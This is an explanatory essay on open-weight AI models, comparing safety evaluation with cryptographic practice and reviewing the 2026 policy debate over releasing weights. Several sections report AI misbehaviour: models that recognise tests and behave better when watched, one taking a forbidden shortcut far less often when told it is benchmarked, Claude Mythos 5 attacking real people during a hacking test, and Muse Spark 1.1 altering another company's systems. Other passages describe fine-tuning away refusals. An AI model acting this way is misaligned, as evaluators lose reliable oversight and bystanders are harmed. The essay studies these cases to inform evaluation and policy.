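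The missing data also makes R1's test scores harder to interpret, because a model can do well on a test if it has already seen the answers. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words or word pieces with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. This filter would miss a reworded question, and DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that tests published before 2024 may be contaminated. According to the supplement, DeepSeek took the scores of R1's main rival, OpenAI's o1, from OpenAI's own reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China.

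Guo and colleagues rated R1's safety as "moderate", about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They gave a higher rating to R1 combined with the filter on DeepSeek's own service. That filter sends any conversation containing risky words to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which compares the answer with 11 written standards. The service can then withdraw the answer. People who download R1 get the weights without this filter, though DeepSeek advises them to build something similar. The safety report has sections on public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own tests, other languages and jailbreaks, but none on fine-tuning, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge could undo the model's protections.

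A researcher in AI governance wrote in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the safety tests were thorough but static, whereas real attackers adapt. The researcher also objected that the paper did not explain where the data came from or who is responsible if the model produces something harmful. The complaint about data is slightly too strong, since the supplement names web pages and e-books as sources. But "web pages" could mean almost any text online, so a referee cannot use that description to check the data for bias, copyright problems or dangerous material.

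Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, another referee, was more positive. He told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which lets other people verify and improve its algorithms. He also thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model. As journal reviews usually do, the review made the paper clearer, and it led to the first published figure for the cost of training R1 from its base model ($294,000). The referees were not carrying out a safety inspection, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing a flaw that appeared when a request for code mentioned Tibet.

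### Audits of benchmarks and disclosure

R1's paper is more open than most. Wider audits have found that weak tests and missing information are common across the field.

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or uncertainty estimates for comparing models. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a difference in scores is real or due to chance. The biology questions that a program could often answer by choosing the longest option had a different validity problem.

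*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because the questions had changed. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all scored below the average even though they have published the weights of important models, so a company can release a model and still disclose very little about how it made it.

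### Three parallels with computer security

Computer security went through similar arguments about secrecy decades earlier. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) identifies three parallels that AI researchers could learn from.

The first concerns systems too complicated to describe completely. Security engineers handle these by writing a threat model, which sets out what a system protects, against whom and under what conditions. A good threat model is just as clear about what the system does not protect against. Hall and colleagues think AI research has made progress on promising protections but has paid less attention to stating their limits. For an open-weight model, a useful statement might be that its refusals will stop a casual user but not someone who fine-tunes the model on 50 examples. Written assumptions also help when something goes wrong. When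 the mathematical scheme behind SIKE failed, cryptographers could see that SIKE depended on it.

The second parallel Hall and colleagues draw is the value of many people looking for faults. Security took a long time to develop bug bounties (payments for reported flaws), public cipher contests and a tradition of publishing attacks. Companies used to threaten researchers who reported flaws, and some still do. Hall and colleagues see AI at a similarly early stage. The terms of service of many prominent AI products forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some developers have told researchers to remove parts of their findings. Hall and colleagues call for a clear, written disclosure process and consider it critical to protect researchers who report problems ethically.

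Open weights partly solve the problem of access, because a company cannot close the account of someone who runs the model on their own computer. But someone who finds a flaw still has to decide whom to tell. Hall and colleagues give the example of a model that can be made to repeat private text from its training data. The finder could report this to the developer, the owner of the data or the people the text describes, whose interests may conflict. If the model has open weights, the finder might also need to tell the companies that have built products on it, and nobody has a full list of them.

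The third parallel is trust. Most people cannot judge an encryption method or an AI model, but they often have to depend on one, for example when an employer or a welfare office has chosen it. In other fields, people rely on certification, compulsory testing or ethics boards. Because customers rarely demand transparency and companies gain little by offering it, Hall and colleagues think regulation may be needed.

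Hall and colleagues also concede several differences between models and ciphers. A cipher is separate from the private data people encrypt with it, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so describing the model fully may expose that data. Improving a model's privacy can make it perform worse, and they expect such trade-offs to be harder to manage in AI than in security. Publishing the measures a developer uses to train or judge a model can also make those measures easier to game. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in security, where publishing a system's details does not ordinarily make it worse at its job.

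### The comparison row by row

| | Cipher | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Full specification | A public document from which anyone can build an identical copy | Weights and code reproduce the model, but usually not its training |
| Stated claim | The least work that any attack should need | Often a general rating, such as "moderate" safety |
| Definition of a break | Any attack that needs less work than claimed | No common definition |
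| Cost of checking a reported failure | Often seconds or hours, if the attack can run | From minutes for one bad answer to months for a claim about real harm |
| Stability of the object tested | Fixed | Changes with updates, fine-tuning, tools and settings |
| Replacement after failure | Slow, and old messages stay exposed | Fast on the developer's service, impossible to enforce for downloaded copies |

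A cipher's specification describes what the cipher does and defines what it should do. If two programs encrypt the same message with the same key and get different results, at least one of them is wrong, and reviewers can check the specification to find out which. A model's weights determine what the model does, but no document defines the right answer to every request, so a reviewer who sees a strange answer may not know whether it is a fault.

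**Stated claim.** The designers of AES had to meet a numerical target. DeepSeek's rating of "moderate" compares its model with others on particular tests, and it would be hard to prove wrong. A claim closer to a cryptographer's would be that nobody with $1,000 of computing and public data can train the model to pass a named test of dangerous knowledge. Developers seldom make such claims, though some of the retraining experiments come close to testing them.

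**Definition of a break.** One successful attack is enough to break a cipher. One harmful answer does not settle much about a model, since nearly every model will give one eventually, so reviewers need a limit on how often it may happen. Testing against such a limit takes many trials:

n ≈ 3 / p

If p is the highest acceptable failure rate, a model has to pass about n = 3/p tests in a row before a reviewer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is lower. A limit of one failure in a thousand requires about 3,000 tests, and one in a million requires about three million. These figures hold only if the tests resemble the requests the model will later receive, but attackers choose the requests most likely to make it fail.

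Some results in cryptography can be checked almost instantly. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI models were used to attack Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. It should be practically impossible to find two different files with the same fingerprint. The system found two inputs with the same fingerprint for a weakened version with six rounds, which solved a public challenge that had been open for 15 years. Anyone can run the function on both inputs and compare the results within milliseconds. The result does not break SHA-3 itself, which uses 24 rounds and a larger internal state.

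A report about a model is sometimes as easy to check. If the model has written a program that breaks into another program, a reviewer can run the first program. But models often give different answers to the same request. If a fault appears on average once in 50 attempts, then by the formula above a reviewer needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the claim is that a model helps beginners do dangerous biology, checking it may take a trial like the eight-week laboratory trial, which still left a wide range of possible answers.

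A cipher's calculation does not change after publication, whereas a model's results depend on the software around it, as the Japanese tests of GLM-5.3 showed. Hosted models can also change without the user noticing. Open-weight models are more like ciphers than closed ones are, because a downloaded file stays the same and reviewers in different countries can be certain that they are testing the same weights.

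A broken cipher is hard to replace. Liu and colleagues estimate that designing and standardising a new one takes five to ten years, and anyone who recorded messages encrypted with the broken cipher can read them even after it is replaced. Whether an AI model can be replaced for everyone depends on who holds the copies. OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o but not with gpt-oss, because users have their own copies of gpt-oss.

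### How far standards have got

Nobody can write a single definition of failure for everything a language model does. Several groups are working on more limited standards.

NIST has started with testing methods. In January 2026 it published draft voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks for language models, which covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the result. The guidance could prevent mistakes like the Japanese one from going unnoticed, but it does not set a score at which a model is too dangerous to publish, whereas NIST's cipher contests had a threshold from the start.

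*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, since a short visit based largely on what a company chooses to show should not count for as much as long, independent access. Auditors at the lowest level examine a system for a limited time, while those at the highest would check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for all leading developers and the second-lowest as an early goal for the most advanced. Some new laws will require audits, but an audit can only compare a company with a standard, and the standards for dangerous capabilities are still underdeveloped.

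National institutes have also tested models together to see whether their methods agree. Their first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and later rounds covered more languages, as well as models that operate tools. Open weights make joint testing easier because each institute can run its own copy. CAISI and AISI also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights came out. The institutes can compare methods and warn the public, but developers don't need their approval to release a model.

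#### Proving which model was tested

Another weakness of auditing a hosted model is that outsiders usually cannot tell whether the company sells the same version it tested. The company may have switched versions on purpose or updated the model since the audit.

A cryptographic fingerprint of the kind that Keccak produces is part of the solution. A developer could publish the fingerprint of the weights it tested along with the results. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. People who download an open-weight model can already compare its fingerprint with the published one, but customers of a hosted model cannot, because they never see the file.

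There are several ways to give those customers some assurance:

- The company could make the model's calculations exactly repeatable, so that an auditor who sends the same request to the tested version and the public one should get the same answer.
- It could run the safety tests inside a protected part of a processor that signs a record of the weights, the requests and the full set of answers. That would make it harder to leave out embarrassing results.
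- It could deposit a copy of the weights with a third party and agree on a date for publishing them, perhaps once equally strong models are public anyway. Anyone could then repeat the tests.
- It could supply a mathematical proof that a particular answer came from the model with the published fingerprint, without revealing the weights. Such proofs take a great deal of computation for large models.

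Some makers of operating systems let outsiders rebuild a program from its source code and confirm that the result matches the released version. The leading hosted models have no equivalent check. Even if they did, a matching fingerprint would show only that the weights were the same, and the filters, instructions and tools around them could still differ.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a cipher, an AI model can behave differently when someone is examining it, if its input contains signs of a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In a test by AISI, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered it possible in 96% of cases that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

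The figure alone does not show that the model behaved better because of it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models acted in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models did worse in the tests, although a model trying to look good would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. Many of the failures may therefore have occurred because the models guessed wrongly what the testers wanted.

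*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more worrying pattern in a newer model. peralice gave models a task with an obvious but forbidden shortcut, then added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also told the model roughly what the test measured, so the result fits with what Hsu and Arnesen found. Still, a tester who saw only the 7% would have greatly underestimated how often the model took the shortcut without the line.

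Open-weight models are also getting better at recognising tests. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Public weights give reviewers more ways to deal with this. They can look for the internal pattern that accompanies such remarks, suppress it as Arditi's team did with refusals, and see whether the model then behaves differently. They can also train the model to cooperate fully, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which gives a better idea of its abilities than prompting alone.

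The opposite mistake can also be dangerous. During one of AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

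### Where the analogy is weakest

Neither testing nor publishing a cipher puts bystanders at risk. Publishing a cipher shows attackers how it works, whereas publishing an AI model's weights can give them a tool for breaking into other people's systems.

Hall and colleagues respond to worries about misuse by pointing to encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. Criminals use both, but security researchers have defended them because the same functions protect journalists and dissidents, and because studying them openly helps people understand the harms. As this comparison shows, a published cipher does give criminals privacy, but it mostly helps them by making police work harder. It does not find flaws in a hospital's booking software, as an AI model might. Hall and colleagues call the parallel limited and say that the right decision depends on the context.

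Cryptographers publish a design and attack it for years before they start to depend on it. Nobody was using HAWK when it failed. A model with open weights, by contrast, is in use from the first day, so reviewers and attackers start work at the same time.

Kerckhoffs's principle relies on a secret key, and an open-weight model has no equivalent. The principle may be more useful to developers of closed models, because it gives them reason to consider what would happen if someone stole the weights and to avoid relying on attackers not knowing how the filters work.

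A closer precedent from security may be the release of anonymised data, which Hall and colleagues use as a case study. Organisations including AOL and Netflix published records of what people had searched for or watched, with the names removed. Researchers then showed that they could identify some of those people. As with model weights, the harm came from the published files themselves, and nobody could take them back. Researchers kept publishing their methods and attacks, but organisations became more reluctant to publish the data.

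The field also gained a definition that people could test, called differential privacy. It limits how much any one person's data can affect what is published:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including someone's data can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely. The definition's guarantee is weaker than perfect anonymity, which researchers came to regard as probably unattainable, but it is precise enough for someone to show that a system fails to meet it.

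Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion by Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, that AI has more in common with biosecurity than with computer security, because flaws in AI and biosecurity are both hard to fix. On that view, governments would have a larger role in deciding what is safe to publish.

Liu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They want powerful AI for cryptanalysis to be open to everyone, partly because closed services often refuse legitimate research, and they present this as an update of Kerckhoffs's principle. Their work makes a good practical case for openness. They used open-weight models alongside closed ones, and the AI models cost less than $1,000 for 13 results, not counting the computing needed to run the attacks. But Kerckhoffs was writing about the system under attack, not the attacker's tools. He reasoned that the enemy will eventually get a copy of the system.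 That supports publishing a model only if attackers would soon have an equally good one anyway, and how soon depends on the model.

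## Positions, surveys and rules on releasing weights

In July 2026 the argument over how soon attackers would get strong models anyway moved from research papers to policymakers in Washington. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, and some American officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. They suspected Chinese developers of improper distillation (training one model on another's answers). More than 200 companies signed a letter in defence of open weights, Anthropic published a reply, and critics accused both sides of protecting their own businesses.

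### Open release by default

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about economics. The signatories say open weights let a university or small company build on an advanced model without training one, keep its data on its own computers and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models as strong as the advanced AI attackers will use. They add that if everyone relies on a few closed models, a breach or hidden fault in one can affect everyone, and outsiders may never see it. With open weights, they argue, many people can look for faults and develop safeguards.

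The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. They rely on the record of open-source software to argue that openness makes a model safer, and offer no measurements to show it. The comparison with open-source software works better for finding faults than for repairing them, since developers cannot update the copies people already have.

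One argument for releasing weights is that it limits the concentration of power. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June, every customer lost Fable 5 at once. Nobody could have cut off a hospital running a downloaded model on its own machines. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a broader version of the point in an August manifesto, quoted in Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*, where he objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. But releasing weights spreads the use of a model more than the ability to make one, because a company with enough chips to train the next model keeps that power whether or not it publishes this one.

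Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X. He wrote that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, and that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", as The State of AI reported.

Andrew Ng gives a more concrete reason. After two closed models refused to finish a security review of his team's program, he wrote in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that he could see no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. Security officers at several companies had told him that similar refusals frustrated them. However, the program is open source, so an attacker could have sent the same code with the same request, and the host could not have distinguished the attacker from Ng's team. Checking users' identities solves that problem for those who apply in time. Z.ai argues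 that small security teams and volunteer developers are left without access.

Other supporters are more concerned about China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules that penalise open models would let other countries take the lead in them. A commentary in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models whatever the US government does, so shutting down American ones would send users to Chinese ones. This argument is about influence, but which country published a model matters little if the model can help someone start an epidemic.

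Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that run downloaded models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them, and smaller companies build products on them to avoid paying per request. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and noted that OpenAI had joined late. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had said the two companies shared a position. The next day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though Fortune (2026) noted that he did not directly oppose a ban on Chinese models. Google signed at about the same time as OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model on which all three companies still depended.

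### Withholding the most dangerous models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the letter's best-known critic, although he agrees with much of it. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, since it could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army. His second fear is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may add to this risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither fear,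 because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He disagrees with the signatories about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years at best. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports his view, since publication helps defenders least when they have no quick fix.

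According to Transformer, the non-profit SecureBio estimated that Kimi K3, the model that set off the dispute, was about 8.1 months behind the best closed models in biology capabilities. Kimi K3 refused 26.9% of hazardous biology requests, compared with over 90% for the leading closed models. The estimated lag matters more than the refusal rate, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

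Brockman's warning in *The Defender's Window* concerned cybersecurity. He explained that OpenAI had begun earlier in 2026 to release its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders. Other developers had since published models only a few months behind. He expected the next such model, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3. He gave companies ten recommendations for using the time they had left, starting with support from senior management, but did not ask anyone to stop the release.

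To show how fast defenders could work, Brockman had GPT-5.6 Sol inspect his personal website. The model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. But the site is simple, and Brockman could approve every change himself. Volunteers who maintain shared software had repaired few of the flaws reported under Project Glasswing, so finding flaws quickly does not guarantee that a few months will be enough to fix them.

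In the same post, Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking abilities, as the accidental attack on Hugging Face showed. This helps the other side, because it is the kind of hidden failure in a closed model that the letter warned about. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* adds that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed such risks and moved its work to other teams.

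David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. Amodei replies that he opposes a ban on Chinese models, which would have shielded American companies. Proposals for compulsory testing would also exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. However, the limits he requests on chips and distillation would serve Anthropic's interests by slowing its cheapest competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but objects that restricting access may favour large companies without stopping sophisticated actors. These points can both be true if, as Commey's model suggests, restriction mainly delays opportunists.

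### Release that depends on test results

A third group would decide model by model. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose tiers of access in which developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it more openly. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, just as UK Biobank gives medical data to approved scientists. Others could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might never be safe enough for any open tier.

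Advocates of a common standard cite a comparison from 2025. Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that two companies can treat similar models very differently and that outsiders have no agreed way to judge which is right. It cannot prove that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4, because the benchmarks did not measure help with weapons.

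A leak undermines the tier for approved researchers more than it would undermine a similar tier for medical data. Leaked patient records harm mainly the people in them, but leaked weights are available to anyone, as if the developer had released them openly. A sandbox avoids this risk, but it also prevents some of the research for which people want weights.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger, then at the research organisation GovAI, and colleagues asked which goals open release serves, such as outside evaluation or wider participation in research, and whether developers could achieve them in other ways. For example, a company could give auditors deep access or pay people who report faults. These substitutes work best for evaluation and do little for a business that wants a model nobody can take away from it.

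More recently, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, proposed releasing each model in stages, from a monitored service to full publication. SmarterX summarises the rule as widening access only when the evidence supports it. What evidence would be enough remains unsettled. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss, which it says may seem sensible, because the company compared its model with whatever else was available, used its own framework and had no external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba then released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

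In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University defends compulsory review against two common objections. The first is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because attackers will remove them. He answers that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weak, since a company can monitor its own fine-tuning service and refuse a customer. A stronger reply is that testers can remove the safeguards before testing the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so that the result doesn't depend on them.

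The second objection is that nobody could enforce a ban on a model that failed. Once the weights are out, a ban would bind legitimate American companies while attackers abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns even though some criminals ignore the law. He adds that attackers need a website to download the model from and often a rented computer to run it on, and that many of the companies that provide these are subject to American law.

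MacCarthy's argument is stronger for larger models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Holding them in memory requires about 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each, so most users would have to rent the hardware. GLM-5.3 can run in 217 gigabytes of memory, which a modestly funded group could buy. For computers outside American jurisdiction, MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China, which he thinks the US government could encourage by making compliance with safety rules a condition of selling to Americans.

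### What surveys can and cannot show

No one appears to have recently surveyed a large, representative sample of AI researchers or the public on whether developers should publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities, but older surveys covered related questions. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and a majority agreed that institutions should review research for potential harms before publishing it. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language technology researchers, and 59% agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways.

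Both results are dated because the respondents answered before any public model could break into a computer network. The questions also did not distinguish between publishing a paper, offering a service and releasing weights. A respondent could support review before publication and still expect most reviews to end in release.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual chance of one that killed more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, but only to 0.4% if DNA suppliers also had to screen orders and AI companies had to use safeguards. The last figure combines two measures, so it does not isolate the effect of keeping weights closed. The estimates are also judgements by a small,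 selected group, and such epidemics are too rare to check them against.

McKinsey, working with Mozilla and another partner, surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and developers in 41 countries for a 2025 report. About three-quarters expected their organisations to use more open-source AI. The survey measured demand only among people who already work with the technology.

Signature counts are poor substitutes for surveys because they include only people who agreed. Willison also describes a letter that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies had signed by late July, asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development, but it contains no position on releasing weights. A useful survey needs to specify the model's abilities and the alternatives, because someone who opposes publishing a strong hacking model today might accept it after three months of repairs, or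 if a rival were about to publish an equally capable one.

### From monitoring to a federal review

The first detailed American policy on open weights came in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict them for the time being. After reading more than 300 public comments, the NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to establish either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, check it against thresholds for action, and keep the ability to restrict models later. The NTIA judged the models by their marginal risk but left others to set the thresholds.

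The Trump administration revoked the executive order behind that report in January 2025, and its AI Action Plan in July 2025 encouraged open models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (August 2026) reported that a senior official wanted other countries to adopt American open models. The government had also begun to prepare for dangerous models through a June 2026 executive order that required national security agencies to create classified tests of AI systems' hacking abilities.

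The White House finished a voluntary review framework in August without publishing it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework gives the government 30 days to examine a model before release. During that time, the developer has to limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a secure environment and log who uses it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public.

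MacCarthy illustrates the effect of that exclusion with two Meta models. During testing in 2026, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. That decision would exempt the newer model from review under the August framework, although publication would also make any fault harder to correct. He adds that the review is voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or another penalty.

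Transformer soon reported, citing WIRED, that the White House planned to include open-weight models once their hacking abilities reached the level of Claude Mythos. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not check how the administration would apply that threshold.

Even if the framework included open models, it would not cover the Chinese developers unless they chose to take part. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Companies join it to stay on good terms with the US government, and doing so matters much less to Moonshot or Alibaba than to Meta.

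### Rules in Europe, the states and China

| Rule | Main duties | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation for general-purpose models; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful | Exempt from some documentation, unless they are among the most powerful |
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | No general exemption |
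| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No general exemption |
| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties; annual independent audits from 2028 | Duties depend on the developer's size |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Content control and users' rights on public services | Apply to both kinds; no ban on publishing weights |

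The EU exemption is partial in two ways. A developer that publishes a model's weights, describes its design and uses a genuinely open licence does not have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and customers. It still has to follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. And it loses the exemption if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A standard estimate of that number is:

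C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents, even if it releases the weights for free.

The rules are much lighter for people who alter a published model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they count as providers of a new model only if their changes took more than about a third of the original training computation. Retraining the Llama model on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, would take roughly one fifty-thousandth of that computation. Someone could therefore remove a model's refusals without taking on a provider's duties under the Act,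 though other laws would still apply to any crime. Özcan and colleagues note that, because developers cannot easily monitor published models, the voluntary code accompanying the Act emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to those who build on the models.

The state laws mainly require disclosure. California's applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, with the heaviest duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's reporting rules use the same revenue threshold, according to the trade publication The Paypers. A small company could therefore publish a highly capable model and avoid most of these duties. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors will be able to check whether a company followed its own safety framework,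 but the framework may not require testing the model after fine-tuning.

Incident reports will also reveal less about open models than closed ones, because a company that has published its weights may learn about an attack only from the news.

China's government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has so far chosen not to. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, which some observers took as approval of open weights regardless of risk. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next recommendation was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable. Chinese regulations also emphasize development and security equally.

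Webster sees practical reasons to allow publication. Open models win foreign users and attract investors and staff to Chinese start-ups that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach people, and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. Z.ai was still holding back GLM-5.3's weights when his article appeared, but later released them.

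### The limits of export controls

Export law can restrict unpublished files much more easily than published ones. American export rules generally do not cover published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration dropped the plan four months later.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how much export controls can do when a company hosts the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched off its two models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. No similar order could have switched off GLM-5.2. Khawam concludes that controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

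Chips are the most promising target for controls, because training a leading model takes thousands of them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers in other countries. Amodei supports chip limits partly because they make it harder to train models that American law cannot reach. Chip limits do not affect models that people can already download. A column in Lawfare rejects the assumption that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

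The US government has other ways to act against the companies. As of mid-October it had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. These measures may reduce the use of Chinese models in American offices, but procurement limits don't affect criminals.

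### Where practice is converging

Developers on both sides increasingly test for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way, and Z.ai tested GLM-5.3. Amodei reports that recent industry proposals would require tests of the most capable models regardless of country or openness. Even the July letter supports rigorous evaluation, though it does not call for compulsory tests before release.

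A period of restricted access is also becoming more common for models that are good at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week hold with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest security models. The American framework allows 30 days for review, which Zuckerberg thinks is long enough for the United States to lose its lead. None of these periods is based on an estimate of how long defenders need to repair their systems.

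Developers have no shared threshold for withholding a model, and no outside body has clearly established authority to make them withhold one. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights even though CAISI and AISI had just reported that the model could attack poorly defended company networks by itself.

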